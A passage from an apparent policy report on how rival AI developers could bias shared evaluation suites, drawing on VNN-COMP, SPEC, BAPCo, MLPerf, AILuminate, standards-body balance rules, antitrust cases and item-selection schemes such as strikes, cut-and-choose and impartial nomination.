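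α,β-CROWN's lead also has an innocent explanation. NeuralSAT scored at least 99 on ten of the 12 benchmarks that came from other people, so even a much better tool could hardly have pulled ahead there. The α,β-CROWN team's benchmarks were harder and left more room for a lead. On difficult benchmarks from other people, α,β-CROWN did well too. It solved 171 items in Relusplitter, the benchmark co-written by a NeuralSAT developer, while the next-best tool solved 77. Its team had also removed items from CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet that a simpler version of its own method could already prove, which probably didn't help it. The results are consistent with a better tool, a favourable choice of benchmarks, or some of each.

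There seems to be no published study of whether entrants in the SAT Competition or VNN-COMP do better on benchmarks they contributed themselves, even though VNN-COMP names its benchmark proposers and publishes detailed results. A proper study would cover several years and compare benchmarks of equal difficulty.

### When a rival's test exposes a real error

The strongest evidence for competition in VNN-COMP comes from errors that rivals found. In the 2024 contest, the α,β-CROWN team discovered an error involving the ViT benchmark, in which a rival tool, Marabou, could wrongly report that a network was safe (Brix, Bak and colleagues, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, 2024). Marabou's developers then began looking for a fix.

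The α,β-CROWN team later helped build SoundnessBench, a benchmark designed to catch this kind of mistake. Every item contains a hidden counterexample, so a tool that claims to have proved an item safe has almost certainly made an error. In 2025, NeuralSAT made 12 such claims and CORA made 18.

Whether the tools lost points for those claims depended on the scoring rule. The organisers had found that some counterexamples worked on one computer and narrowly failed on another because of rounding, so they published two rankings. Under the strict rule, NeuralSAT received points for its 12 claims and scored 84 on SoundnessBench. Under a rule that allowed a small margin for rounding, it lost 150 points for each claim and scored zero, and α,β-CROWN's overall lead grew from 136.7 points to 239.9.

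The change also reversed the result on CIFAR100, where another tool, NNV, had outscored α,β-CROWN. NNV reported 190 of the 200 items as verified, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29, so the two tools must have disagreed on at least 19. With the margin for rounding, the organisers counted 19 of NNV's answers as wrong, and its score fell from 100 to zero.

Rivals could expose these errors because a counterexample is easy to check. Anyone can run the network on the input the tool supplies and see whether the output breaks the rule. Some AI test items can be checked similarly, such as coding tasks where a program either passes its tests or doesn't. Others depend on a judgement about whether an answer was deceptive or a refusal was reasonable, so a developer could dispute a rival's item indefinitely. VNN-COMP's benchmarks and results are also public, whereas a safety suite may have to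 stay secret, which would prevent outsiders from finding mistakes in it.

### ARCH-COMP's disclaimer

ARCH-COMP, a related contest, avoids some of these difficulties by not declaring a winner. It includes a category for tools that check systems controlled by neural networks, such as a car's cruise control. Participants choose the benchmarks in an online forum, and the 2026 edition had four tools and the same 12 benchmarks as the year before.

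The organisers and participants say in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) that reaching a consensus required compromises, so "some tools may benefit more from the presented choice than others". They describe the contest as friendly and say its goal is to present the range of existing solutions, not to rank them.

That is a reasonable position for a survey of research tools, since no team loses a prize or a market because of the choice. An organiser that certifies AI systems couldn't rely on the same disclaimer. If a different compromise over the items would have changed who passed, a developer that failed could fairly ask why the chosen compromise should decide whether it may sell its model.

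## How benchmark consortia and standards bodies handle competing members

Computer makers have judged one another's products with jointly chosen tests since 1988, when Hewlett-Packard, Sun, Apollo and MIPS founded the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC). Its best-known suites measure how fast a processor, its memory and its compiler run real programs. A compiler translates source code into instructions for a particular processor. Each item in a suite consists of a program, its input data and a check on its output. Server buyers rely on the scores, so SPEC's members have good reason to prefer programs that run well on their own machines.

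### How SPEC chose the programs for CPU2000

*SPEC CPU2000* (Henning, 2000) describes how the consortium built one of these suites. Henning worked for Compaq and took part in the process. SPEC's members and the public submitted candidate programs, and engineers from the member companies then tried to make each one run on every kind of machine.

Engineers from rival companies did much of this work in week-long meetings, sitting at the same screens. By one such week in February 1999, they had 34 candidates and were testing them on 18 platforms from seven hardware companies. Only 19 candidates ran correctly on all the platforms. During the week, the engineers cut the number of known problems from 100 to 49.

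When a program failed on one company's system, SPEC had to find out whether the program or the system was at fault. A physics program, sixtrack, gave wrong answers with one member's compiler, but the compiler was at fault, so the program stayed in the suite. In a face-recognition program, small rounding differences changed how many steps it took to match a face. Two machines could both find the right face while doing different amounts of work, which would have made the speed comparison unfair. SPEC kept the program but required the total number of steps to be within 0.1% of the expected number.

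The members then voted on the candidate programs. They could support a program because it had many users, solved an interesting problem or added variety, or oppose it because it resembled another candidate or did different work on different machines. To inform the vote, all the members submitted technical data at the same time, so nobody had to go first. The data covered, for instance, how each program used memory, and the committee kept it confidential.

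### Why SPEC's members don't simply vote for their own machines

A program can favour one machine even if it meets all these criteria. Henning compares three computers with versions of the same Alpha processor. One had a clock speed only 7% higher than another's but ran art, an image-recognition program, 61% faster. The program's data almost fitted into the faster machine's four-megabyte cache, a small, fast memory, while the other machine's cache held only two megabytes.

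SPEC combines the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root. CPU2000 had 14 programs in its floating-point suite. If the two machines had tied on the other 13, art alone would have given the first one a lead of

$$1.61^{1/14} - 1 \approx 3.5\%$$

A company that sold machines with four-megabyte caches could therefore have gained by voting for art and defended its vote on technical grounds.

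Henning admits that members are tempted to vote this way, but he gives two reasons why the temptation has little influence. First, members generally don't know how fast a candidate runs on their competitors' hardware, and they can't buy unreleased processors to find out. Second, an open appeal to vote for a program because it helps one company would backfire, while arguments for removing an unfair advantage quickly attract support.

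The first reason applies poorly to AI, because a developer can run candidate items on its rivals' current models, and some of the weaknesses it finds will persist in the next versions. The second reason does apply, but a developer doesn't need to make a blatant appeal if it can find a respectable argument for the item it wants.

### Open calls and earned votes

Henning (2007) reports in *SPEC CPU2006 Analysis Papers* that SPEC's analysts examined where each candidate program for CPU2006 spent its time, how well it complied with language standards and how much memory it used. One of the papers he introduces measured how similar the chosen programs were to one another. Similarity also affects fairness, because two nearly identical programs give double weight to whatever machine runs them well.

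SPEC has also paid outsiders for programs. A call that ran from 2008 to 2010 offered $5,000 for each program that reached the final suite. The call for the current suite, CPU 2026, ran from February 2020 to March 2023 and offered up to $9,000 for work divided into six steps.

| Step | What happens | Payment to the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The outsider proposes a program and signs the legal paperwork | None |
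| 2 | The outsider makes it run in SPEC's software on Windows and Unix | $1,500 |
| 3 | The outsider supplies inputs of several sizes, and SPEC checks where the program spends its time | $1,500 to $2,500 |
| 4 | The outsider helps to fix failures on other machines and compilers | $1,500 to $2,000 |
| 5 | The processor committee decides whether to recommend the program | None |
| 6 | SPEC's wider Open Systems Group accepts it | $3,000 |

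Companies could not enter, and neither could member companies' employees, contractors or their immediate families. An outsider could earn up to $6,000 of the money for finished work, even if the committee later rejected the program.

SPEC received 33 candidate programs from outsiders and put 24 of them in the suite. SPEC (2026) announced in May that its committee had considered more than 70 applications in total and chosen 38, from which it made 52 benchmarks. These figures come from two documents. If both count programs the same way, outsiders supplied about 63% of the chosen applications. Some of the others were updated versions of programs from the previous suite.

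The competing companies thus did most of the choosing but supplied a minority of the items. They could still have chosen items to favor their own machines, but their scope for this was limited. SPEC's committee picked 38 items from a little over 70, and every member could see the rejected ones, whereas a contributor in the running example picks 100 items from 1,000 that nobody else sees.

The committee voting rules in SPEC's policy document (2024) also limit any one company's influence. By default, a motion needs the support of more than two thirds of those voting yes or no, though a committee can switch to a simple majority. A company earns its vote by working on the suite, for a recommended minimum of 48 hours a month, and loses it after missing two meetings in a row. When the suite is nearly finished, all the group's members get four weeks to comment, and then a steering committee and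 the board must approve it.

The 2026 announcement lists 11 companies on the processor committee, including Intel, AMD, Arm and Nvidia. If all 11 vote, a program needs eight votes, so any four companies can block it. The list also includes Dell and HPE, which sell servers with both Intel and AMD processors and so have less reason than the chip makers to favour either.

If only the three founders of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI voted, the same rule of more than two thirds would require all three votes, giving each founder a veto over every item. Under a simple majority, any two could impose items on the third. None of the three sells everyone's products as Dell does, but an AI body could fill that role by giving votes to cloud companies or large customers that use several developers' models.

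### Public items and secret items

Once SPEC releases a suite, anyone can buy the source code, and accredited academic institutions get it free. A competitor, journalist or researcher who suspects a program is unfair can examine it. Companies can also tune their products to the programs, which SPEC tries to limit with a rule that any optimisation must also speed up a larger class of work. According to Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks*, SPEC effectively invalidated more than 2,600 published results because of an optimisation in an Intel compiler.

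The organiser of a shared AI evaluation suite has stronger reasons than SPEC to keep test items secret, because developers can train on published items and a safety suite may contain instructions that would help an attacker. But secrecy prevents the kind of outside inspection that discourages SPEC's members from choosing unfair programs.

Some of SPEC's rules help the consortium recruit members but would be a mistake in certification. When it launches a suite, SPEC may let companies submit results "blind" and then compare them privately for 24 hours. A company that scored 100 when a rival scored 250, for example, can withdraw its result to avoid ridicule, and SPEC doesn't keep the withdrawn result. This encourages companies to take part, but in a shared AI suite it would let developers hide the failures the suite was meant to find.

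### AMD's complaint about SYSmark 2002

Voting worked less well at the Business Applications Performance Corporation (BAPCo), a consortium that produces SYSmark, a test of office computers. Intel helped to found BAPCo and AMD didn't, according to eWeek's *Benchmarks Challenged*. PC World's *AMD Complains of Benchmark Bias* lists AMD as a member by the time the 2002 version of SYSmark came out. AMD said that BAPCo had redesigned that version to favour Intel's Pentium 4 processor. It identified 14 tests from the previous version that BAPCo had removed, all of which had favoured AMD's Athlon, and several new tasks that all favoured the Pentium 4.

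All 14 removed tests that AMD pointed out favoured AMD, but AMD chose which tests to point out. If BAPCo had removed 28 tests, half favouring each company, AMD could have made the same complaint. Tests of the same program also tend to favour the same processor, so the 14 results aren't independent. For both reasons, the complaint is weaker evidence of bias than it would be if the 14 were independent, randomly chosen removals, in which case the chance of all of them favouring AMD would be one in 16,384 if each were equally likely to favour either company. Judging the complaint would require the complete list of additions and removals, with both companies' results on each.

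The Athlon may also have done worse on the new tasks because people's work had changed. A consortium has to replace old items, and doing so will rarely affect rivals equally.

### Three companies leave BAPCo

In June 2011, AMD resigned from BAPCo and refused to endorse SYSmark 2012 (AMD, 2011). Nvidia and VIA left too. Nvidia gave no reason, but VIA said the tests didn't reflect how people really use computers (Walton, 2011, *AMD Resigns from BAPCo Over SYSmark 2012 Concerns*).

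AMD objected in particular to the weights. It said a few operations determined most of the score, and that much of the score came from text recognition in scanned documents and file compression, which ordinary users rarely do (TechSpot's *AMD, VIA, Nvidia quit benchmark group due to Intel bias*). Weights can matter as much as the choice of items. If two computers are equally fast on nine tasks and one is twice as fast on a tenth, the faster computer leads by 10% when all tasks count equally, but by 50% when the tenth task supplies half the score.

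AMD also wanted graphics processors to count for more. Nigel Dessau, its marketing chief, complained of workloads that ignore them and "favor our competitor's designs", according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD Won't Endorse SYSmark 2012 Benchmark*. Walton noted that AMD's new chips easily beat Intel's at graphics, so the change would have helped AMD. He also found some support for AMD's complaint, since SYSmark 2012 used Internet Explorer 8 and Firefox 3.6 even though newer versions of both already used the graphics processor. The older browsers may have been current when development began two years earlier.

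BAPCo replied that every member had one vote, that AMD had voted for more than 80% of the development milestones, and that the consortium had supported every proposal AMD made. These figures don't settle whether the test was fair. If there were 20 milestones and AMD lost only the three votes that set the weights, BAPCo's statement would be true and AMD could still have a serious grievance. Or AMD may have accepted the design until it saw that Intel would win.

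BAPCo also accused AMD of breaking its confidentiality agreement by criticising the test in public. AMD said that BAPCo had threatened to expel it over an earlier complaint, which BAPCo denied. A developer that loses a vote over an unfair item in a secret AI suite would face the same difficulty, because it could hardly explain its objection publicly without revealing the item. An organiser could let such developers appeal to an independent person who is allowed to see everything.

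After the departures, Intel was the only PC processor maker on BAPCo's member list. The resignations may have damaged SYSmark's reputation, but they also left Intel's rivals with no say in the next version. An AI developer would gain even less by resigning from a body whose certificate it needed.

### The Federal Trade Commission's case against Intel

In December 2009 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Intel of unlawfully maintaining its monopoly in processors. According to a news report, Betanews' *FTC*, the complaint alleged that benchmarks Intel had publicised did not realistically measure typical use, or overestimated how well Intel's products did against others. One passage concerned an Intel paper that recommended SYSmark 2007 to public bodies and companies.

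The FTC also alleged that Intel secretly redesigned its compiler to slow down software on competitors' processors, then told customers that software ran better on Intel's. If so, compiling a neutrally written program could bias it against a rival's processor. The tools that run an AI test item could have the same effect, so reading the item's text isn't enough to establish that it is fair.

Intel agreed to settle in 2010 (FTC, *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment*, 2010), so the allegations never led to a ruling on whether the benchmarks were misleading. The case was against Intel, not BAPCo, so it doesn't show that Intel controlled the choice of SYSmark's items.

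### MLPerf and AILuminate

MLCommons, whose members include Google, Nvidia, Intel and Microsoft, has experience with both public and secret tests. Its MLPerf suites measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models. Working groups with members from the competing companies choose a small number of tasks and set a reference model, a dataset and a minimum quality for the result of each.

*MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the first MLPerf training suite, which had seven tasks, including image classification, translation and the board game Go. In the "closed" division, everyone has to use a model equivalent to the reference one, so that differences in results reflect the computers rather than the models. Companies can use other models in the "open" division.

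A chip maker would gain if the MLPerf working group chose reference models that suited its chips. MLPerf makes each choice matter less by publishing a separate result for each task and no overall score. Its members don't have to agree on weights, the main cause of the dispute at BAPCo, and a company that does badly on one task can cite a better result on another. A certifier can also publish separate results, but it still has to decide whether the system passes.

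AILuminate, a benchmark that MLCommons launched in December 2024, tests whether chatbots give harmful answers to prompts in 12 categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and weapons of mass destruction. Staff from Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies whose models it tests helped to design it, along with academics and civil society groups.

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) reports that MLCommons commissioned the prompts from outside suppliers rather than taking them from the companies in its working group. The English version has 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 hidden prompts that determine the official grade. Specialised AI models judge the answers. A company in the working group can still influence which hazards count and what makes an answer a violation, but it can't pick 100 prompts that its model is known to handle well.

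Even with half the prompts hidden, developers can gain an advantage from the practice prompts. These come from the same process as the hidden ones, so a developer with access to them can train its model for that style of question. Rivals with the same access can do the same, but they don't have a contributor's knowledge of its own items.

Most of the grades compare a model's rate of harmful answers with that of a reference built from two openly available models. For example, a "very good" model has fewer than half as many violations as the reference. If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of the prompts and the reference to 4%, replacing half the prompts with ones that every model handles safely would cut the rates to 0.5% and 2% but leave the grade unchanged. A relative grade therefore partly corrects for easy items, which are a serious weakness of a fixed pass mark. The top grade, "excellent",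 is still vulnerable because it requires violations on fewer than 0.1% of prompts, regardless of the reference's rate.

### Balance and consensus

Standards bodies, which write rules for products such as wiring and boilers, try to prevent capture by controlling who votes. *Balance* means that no one kind of interest dominates the deciding group. *Consensus* means agreement by more than a bare majority, though not necessarily by everyone, after the group has considered objections and tried to resolve them.

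The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits many US standards bodies, sets out criteria for balanced membership in its *Essential Requirements*. Usually, no interest category may hold more than a third of the seats in a group working on a safety standard, or a majority in other groups. The common categories are producers, users and people with a general interest.

Under the limit for safety standards, a group with four AI developers would need at least eight people from other categories. The effect depends on the voting rule. SPEC requires more than two thirds, which would be nine votes out of 12, so the four developers couldn't admit an easy item by themselves, but they could block a hard one that all their systems fail. If exactly two thirds were enough, the other eight could admit the hard item without them. For safety items, an organiser could go further and keep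 an item in the suite unless most of the non-developers vote to remove it.

The categories are also easier to define for wiring than for AI. A cloud company may use one developer's models and own shares in another. An academic may depend on a laboratory for research money or computing time. If an organiser counts such members as independent, the developers may have more influence than their own seats give them.

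### How steelmakers packed a vote

The US Supreme Court case *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) shows what can happen when votes are easy to obtain. The National Fire Protection Association publishes a model electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. In 1980 it considered whether to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. Until then the code had permitted only metal conduit, mostly steel. Indian Head made plastic conduit, and Allied Tube was the largest US producer of steel conduit.

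An expert panel had supported the proposal, but the association's members could overturn its decision at their annual meeting. Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association, attend the meeting and vote no. Allied Tube alone recruited 155, including the wife of one of its sales directors. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits where to sit and when to vote. None of the recruits spoke about the proposal. It lost by 394 votes to 390.

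The association's board rejected Indian Head's appeal because the steel companies had got around the rules without breaking them. Indian Head then sued under antitrust law, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, which the law automatically triples. Allied Tube argued that it was only trying to influence legislation, which the law protects. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because the association was a private body whose voters included people with a financial interest in restraining competition.

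SPEC's rules make it much harder to pack a committee with allies. Each organisation gets one vote on a committee, and a newcomer must do technical work for four weeks before it can vote. A small AI company might struggle to spare engineers for this, so an organiser could count submitting sound test items or checking other members' items as part of the work. Rivals that already hold most of the seats don't need to pack the committee, so a body with three founding developers has to worry more about its first members than about later ones.

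### Delay and quality

The time it takes to reach consensus may improve the result. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2012) models two companies that each want a committee to adopt their own proposal. Only the company behind a proposal knows how good it is. Each can give in or hold out, and delay hurts both. A company with a better proposal gains more from winning, so it holds out longer. The committee therefore tends to adopt the better proposal, but only after a delay. The delay is longer when companies gain more from having their own proposal adopted instead of their rival's.

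A simple example shows how much delay the improvement is worth. Suppose the value of each proposal is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and one. A coin toss picks a proposal worth 0.5 on average, while the better of the two is worth 0.67. If either would be useful for 12 months from today, and choosing the better one takes *d* months, waiting is worthwhile only if

$$\frac{2}{3}\left(1-\frac{d}{12}\right) > \frac{1}{2}$$

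which means that *d* has to be less than three. For a processor suite that lasts nine years, by the same calculation, the committee could argue for more than two years. An AI suite that needs new items every quarter has about three weeks.

A more serious problem with applying the model to test items is that it assumes the company with the better proposal has more to gain. A developer gains most from an item that favours its own system, which may be a poor item for the suite. If developers hold out longest for the items that favour them most, the delay selects for biased items without improving the suite's quality.

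Simcoe (2012), in *Standard Setting Committees*, tested whether commercial interests slow committees down. He studied the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, over the decade from 1993, when the internet became a business. Standards-track documents, which tell companies how to build compatible products, took longer to finish where commercial participation was higher. He compared them with the organisation's purely informational documents, which gave companies less to fight over. This comparison makes it less likely that the delays arose simply because the work had become more complicated.

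The committees in that study chose designs that companies would have to build into products. Changing one test item among hundreds usually matters less, so disputes over items might be shorter. On the other hand, many participants in the task force had no product to defend, and a small body of AI developers might have no such members.

SPEC avoids some disputes by writing its rules years before it applies them, but its process would be too slow for AI. More than six years passed between the start of its last search for programs and the release of the resulting suite. The organiser of an AI suite could use a slow, balanced process to decide what the suite measures and what makes an item acceptable, then let its own staff choose the items each quarter. Developers would then argue about the rules before they knew which items the rules would admit.

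### Companies in the European AI standards committee

Europe is writing its AI standards through JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Once the European Commission has accepted the finished standards, a company that follows them can presume that it meets the corresponding requirements of the EU's AI Act. Following them is voluntary but likely to be the simplest way to comply.

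Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business influence in European politics, identified 143 members of the committee and found that 55% of them came from companies or consultancies (*Bias Baked In*, 2025). That share would exceed ANSI's limit if they all counted as one category, but consultants may work for clients with different interests, and companies that buy AI don't want the same rules as companies that sell it.

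A count of members also can't show who got their way. National standards bodies hold the formal votes in CEN and CENELEC, so companies can't win a vote just by sending more experts. But the experts write the drafts, so companies can gain influence before the vote, and large companies can pay people to attend years of meetings. Much of the committee's work concerns procedures such as risk management and record-keeping. Whoever writes those rules influences what developers must test, but doesn't choose the individual test items used to score their models.

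### Antitrust limits on rivals who write tests together

Competition law allows rivals to set standards together, since buyers benefit from reliable tests, but not to use a standard as cover for excluding a competitor or fixing prices. In *Allied Tube*, the Supreme Court accepted that standards can help competition if they are based on expert judgement and the procedure keeps members with a stake in the result from biasing it.

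The organiser can be liable as well as its members. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), an official of a company that made boiler safety devices was also vice-chairman of a committee on the society's boiler code. He helped draft a question to the society about a feature of a rival's device, and the committee's chairman wrote a reply suggesting that the device was unsafe. The company's sales staff then used the reply against the rival. The Supreme Court held the society liable, even though it had gained nothing, because the men had acted with its apparent authority.

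The US Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives standards bodies some protection under antitrust law. Courts must weigh the benefits of their standard-setting against the harm to competition, and bodies that notify the government in advance face single rather than triple damages. The protection covers bodies that use open and balanced procedures, but not the companies that take part. Three AI developers that wrote a test in private and used it to keep out a fourth would have a weak claim to that protection.

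SPEC tells its members not to discuss prices or ongoing lawsuits at meetings. AI developers who exchange test items would need further limits, because the items can reveal what a company is about to release. Each developer could send its items and results to the organiser's staff, who would share only what the others need.

Antitrust law is less useful against a suite that is too easy for everyone. If developers agreed to submit only items that all their systems pass, they might be breaking the law. But when a suite has a pass mark, each developer has its own reason to submit such items, and US law generally requires evidence of an agreement, not just similar behaviour. No competitor loses a sale because of an easy test, so none would have Indian Head's reason to sue.

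## Striking items, random draws and leaving out a developer's own items

An organiser that accepts items from rival developers can let each developer remove some of the others' items, exclude a developer's own items when scoring that developer, or draw the suite at random from a larger pool.

The earlier example helps compare these rules. System A passes 70% of 1,000 items and system B passes 50%. If their errors are independent, both pass the same 350 items, only A passes 350, only B passes 150, and neither passes 150.

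### Strikes in a ranking

A *strike* is a contributor's right to remove an item that someone else submitted. Lawyers in US jury trials have a similar right, the peremptory challenge, which lets each side dismiss some jurors without giving a reason.

Suppose neither developer wrote the 1,000 items, both know which ones each system passes, and the organiser will rank the systems. A's developer strikes items that only B passes until none are left, and B's developer does the same with items that only A passes.

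| Strikes allowed to each developer | Items left that only A passes | Items left that only B passes | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 350 | 150 | 70% | 50% |
| 100 | 250 | 50 | 75% | 50% |
| 150 | 200 | 0 | 79% | 50% |
| 250 | 100 | 0 | 75% | 58% |
| 350 or more | 0 | 0 | 70% | 70% |

With 100 strikes each, A still comes first, and its lead grows from 20 points to 25 because the suite has shrunk. Equal numbers of strikes can't put the worse of two systems ahead, since A starts with more items that only it passes, but they can produce a tie if they remove every item on which the systems differ. Unequal numbers can reverse the ranking. If B's developer had 300 strikes and A's had 50, B would come first with 69% to A's 62%.

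Strikes can also undo selective submission. Suppose A's developer submits 100 items that only A passes, B's developer submits 100 that only B passes, and the organiser adds 100 neutral items, of which A passes 70 and B passes 50. Without strikes, A scores 57% and B 50%. If each developer can strike 100 items, the 100 that remain have the same mix as the neutral ones, and the scores return to 70% and 50%. This discards two thirds of the items, and it works only because the organiser supplied some of its own. Otherwise the developers would strike the entire suite.

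The protection weakens with more contributors, because every other developer has a reason to strike an item that only A passes. With four contributors and 100 strikes each, the other three developers could use 300 strikes on such items, while A's developer has only 100.

### Strikes under a pass mark

If the organiser uses a pass mark, each developer will strike the items its own system fails. With unlimited strikes, only the 350 items that both systems pass remain, and both score 100%. Even with 100 strikes each, A's score rises to about 78% and B's to about 56%. On a test of dangerous capabilities, the developers would instead strike items their systems pass. Unlimited strikes would leave only the 150 items that neither passes, and both systems would look harmless.

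Strikes therefore suit rankings much better than certificates. An organiser that certifies systems could let only people without a system in the test strike items, or require developers to show that an item is faulty before striking it.

Developers also have to see the items, and preferably the results, before they can strike sensibly. An organiser could collect the final models first, so that nobody can train on the items before the test. But developers could then train their next models on the items they had seen, so each round would need new items.

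### How people use vetoes

Employers and unions often choose an arbitrator by veto, usually through a procedure called *veto-rank*. Each side receives the same list of candidates, vetoes just under half of them and ranks the rest. The candidate with the best combined rank becomes the arbitrator.

De Clippel, Eliaz and Knight, in *On the Selection of Arbitrators*, compared this with *shortlisting*, in which one side picks just over half the names and the other side chooses from those. They had 158 students play 40 rounds in pairs, choosing among five options worth between nothing and a dollar. In the table, an outcome counts as bad if it gave either player less than their middle option, or if another option would have been better for both.

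| Players' interests | Players who vetoed and ranked truthfully | Bad outcomes with veto-rank | Bad outcomes with shortlisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely opposed | 50% | 27% | 18% |
| Opposed over the best two options | 43% | 9% | 3% |
| Opposed over the best three, with a compromise available | 31% | 12% | 11% |
| Partly opposed in other ways | 26% | 21% | 10% |

A ranking of two systems resembles the first row, because whatever helps one developer hurts the other. Under veto-rank, 41% of outcomes were bad when players met this case early in the session, with little experience. When they met it late, 11% were bad, slightly better than the 13% for shortlisting. AI developers could rehearse their strikes on a computer, so they would probably behave more like the experienced players.

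In the last row, where interests partly overlapped, experience didn't help. Bad outcomes under veto-rank rose from 19% early in the session to 24% late. The players had a reason to veto strategically. If both sides dislike the same two names, for instance, a player may leave one for the other side to veto and veto the other side's favourite instead. Real employers may do this too. In New Jersey arbitration records, de Clippel and colleagues found 249 cases in which an employer ranked the same two arbitrators twice without using either in between. The employer reversed its order in about a third of them.

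An organiser therefore shouldn't treat a strike as evidence that an item is unfair. Developers strike items that hurt their results, and some of those will be good items.

### What jury strikes remove

The order in which people see the candidates also matters. *Exclusion of Extreme Jurors and Minority Representation* (Moro and Van der Linden, 2021) compares two US jury selection procedures. In the *struck* procedure, lawyers see the whole panel before they dismiss anyone. In *strike and replace*, they see a few jurors at a time and must decide whom to dismiss without knowing who comes next.

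In their model, seeing the whole panel lets lawyers remove the most partial jurors more reliably but leaves fewer jurors from minority groups. Using data from Mississippi, they estimated that switching to strike and replace would increase the number of Black jurors in trials of Black defendants by about 4% and lower the conviction rate by about eight percentage points.

Strikes can similarly remove a small topic from a test suite. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 items test customer service in Swahili, and only A handles Swahili well. B's developer could strike all 40 and still have 60 strikes left. Each strike would look reasonable, but the suite would no longer test customer service in Swahili, which its designers wanted to include. The organiser could prevent this by limiting how many items each developer may strike within a topic.

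According to the University of Copenhagen, *Strategic Sample Selection* derives how to design selection when opposing sides have the right to remove jurors. Under the paper's general theorem, selection can help or harm a reader, so strikes may not make the final judgement more accurate for every suite.

### Cut and choose

Two opposed developers can do better than striking items if one sorts the items and the other picks. *Adversarial Selection* (Cohen, Klement and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of the rule that one child cuts a cake and the other chooses a slice.

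Suppose the organiser wants 200 of the 1,000 items. A's developer puts three items in one group and five in each of 199 others, leaving out two. B's developer then picks one item from each group, always the one worst for A. A's developer therefore does best to group the three items most favourable to A together, then the next five, and so on, because B's developer would never pick a strong item grouped with a weak one.

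B's developer ends up with the items ranked 3rd, 8th, 13th and so on, counting from the most favourable to A. Only A passes 70 of these items, only B passes 30, and they do equally well on the other 100. A leads by 40 items out of 200, or 20 points, which is exactly the true gap. The result is the same if B's developer sorts and A's picks. A random draw of 200 items would give the true gap on average, but with a standard error of about four points.

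Cohen and colleagues prove that no other sample of the same size represents the pool better on three standard measures of distance between distributions. In their simulation, 12 items chosen this way from 972 matched the pool about as closely as 259 items drawn at random. Samples produced by striking and replacing items matched it much less closely.

The proof applies to two parties with opposite preferences who both know how the items rank. It also takes the pool as given, so if the developers filled the pool selectively, the sample will reflect their selection.

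Cohen and colleagues also consider parties whose preferences aren't opposed, and show that both then do at least as well as they would against an opponent. They regard this as an advantage, but it would be a serious fault if systems had to reach a pass mark. A's developer could include in every group an item that both systems pass, B's developer could pick that item, and both systems would score 100%.

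### Scoring each system only on other developers' items

An organiser can instead keep every item in the suite but exclude a developer's own items when scoring that developer's system. This works well when systems have to reach a pass mark. Suppose each developer submits 100 items drawn at random from those its own system passes.

| Scoring rule | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Every item counts | 85% | 75% |
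| A developer's own items don't count for its system | 70% | 50% |

With a pass mark of 70%, B earns a certificate when every item counts, but fails when its own developer's items are left out of its score. The corrected scores equal the true pass rates because the systems' errors are independent. If the systems tend to pass the same items, each developer's easy items will also be easy for the other system, and both corrected scores will still be too high.

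The rule also removes most of A's benefit from training on its own items, because that training then raises A's score only if it helps with other developers' items too.

But leaving out a developer's own items creates a new problem, because each developer's system then takes a slightly different test. Suppose four equally good systems each pass 85% of the items from three of the developers but only 65% of the harder items from the fourth. The fourth developer's system takes only the easier items and scores 85%, while the other three score about 78%. With a pass mark of 80%, only the developer that wrote the hardest items would earn a certificate.

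The organiser could correct for difficulty by running an openly available reference model on the same items and comparing each system with it, as the AILuminate benchmark does for most of its grades. This correction would be less reliable if a developer chose items that the reference model passes but rival developers' systems fail.

Developers could also trade favours. A's developer no longer benefits from the easy items it submits, but B's developer does, and can return the favour by submitting easy items of its own. In a suite with quarterly updates, the two could settle into this habit without discussing it.

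### Why the same rule fails in a ranking

Leaving out a developer's own items can make a ranking worse. Suppose two developers each have a system in the ranking. Each gains by lowering the other's score, so each submits 100 items that the other's system fails. If the organiser then scores each system only on the items the rival developer submitted, both systems score zero.

Leaving out a developer's own items when scoring its system also gives the developer more items it can use against a rival. When A's score included its developer's items, the developer wanted the 350 that A passes and B fails. Now it can also use the 150 that both systems fail, because A isn't scored on them. It could even submit impossible items, so the organiser would have to require proof that each item has a solution.

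With three or more developers, the organiser can avoid this by comparing each pair of systems only on items from other developers. For systems A, B and C, it would compare A and B on items from C's developer, A and C on items from B's, and B and C on items from A's. The items A's developer contributes then don't affect how A compares with either rival.

A's developer can still influence A's place, because it supplies the items for the contest between B and C. Suppose A beats C but loses to B. If B also beats C, B comes first with two wins and A comes second. But if A's developer submits items that C passes and B fails, C beats B instead, each system has one win, and A ties for first place.

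### Impartial selection

Economists and computer scientists have studied the same difficulty in prizes that a group awards to one of its own members. In *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, Holzman and Moulin (2013) call a rule *impartial* if no member's vote can affect whether that member wins. They show that forbidding people to vote for themselves isn't enough. For example, if everyone has one vote and Anna would lose a tie-break, she may still be able to win by moving her vote away from the person who would have beaten her.

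With a pass mark, leaving a developer's items out of its own system's score makes the rule impartial in this sense, because the system's certificate depends only on that score. In a ranking, the developer's items can still affect its system's place by changing its rivals' scores.

Holzman and Moulin design impartial rules that divide people into districts of at least three. Anyone nominated by an absolute majority in their own district becomes a local winner. The prize goes to the local winner with the most support from everyone who isn't a local winner. If there are no local winners, it goes to a person named in advance. This method needs at least seven participants, more than twice the number of companies that planned the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

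The price of impartiality is that the best candidate sometimes loses. Holzman and Moulin prove that when each person names one other person, no impartial rule can guarantee both of these things:

- The winner has at least one nomination.
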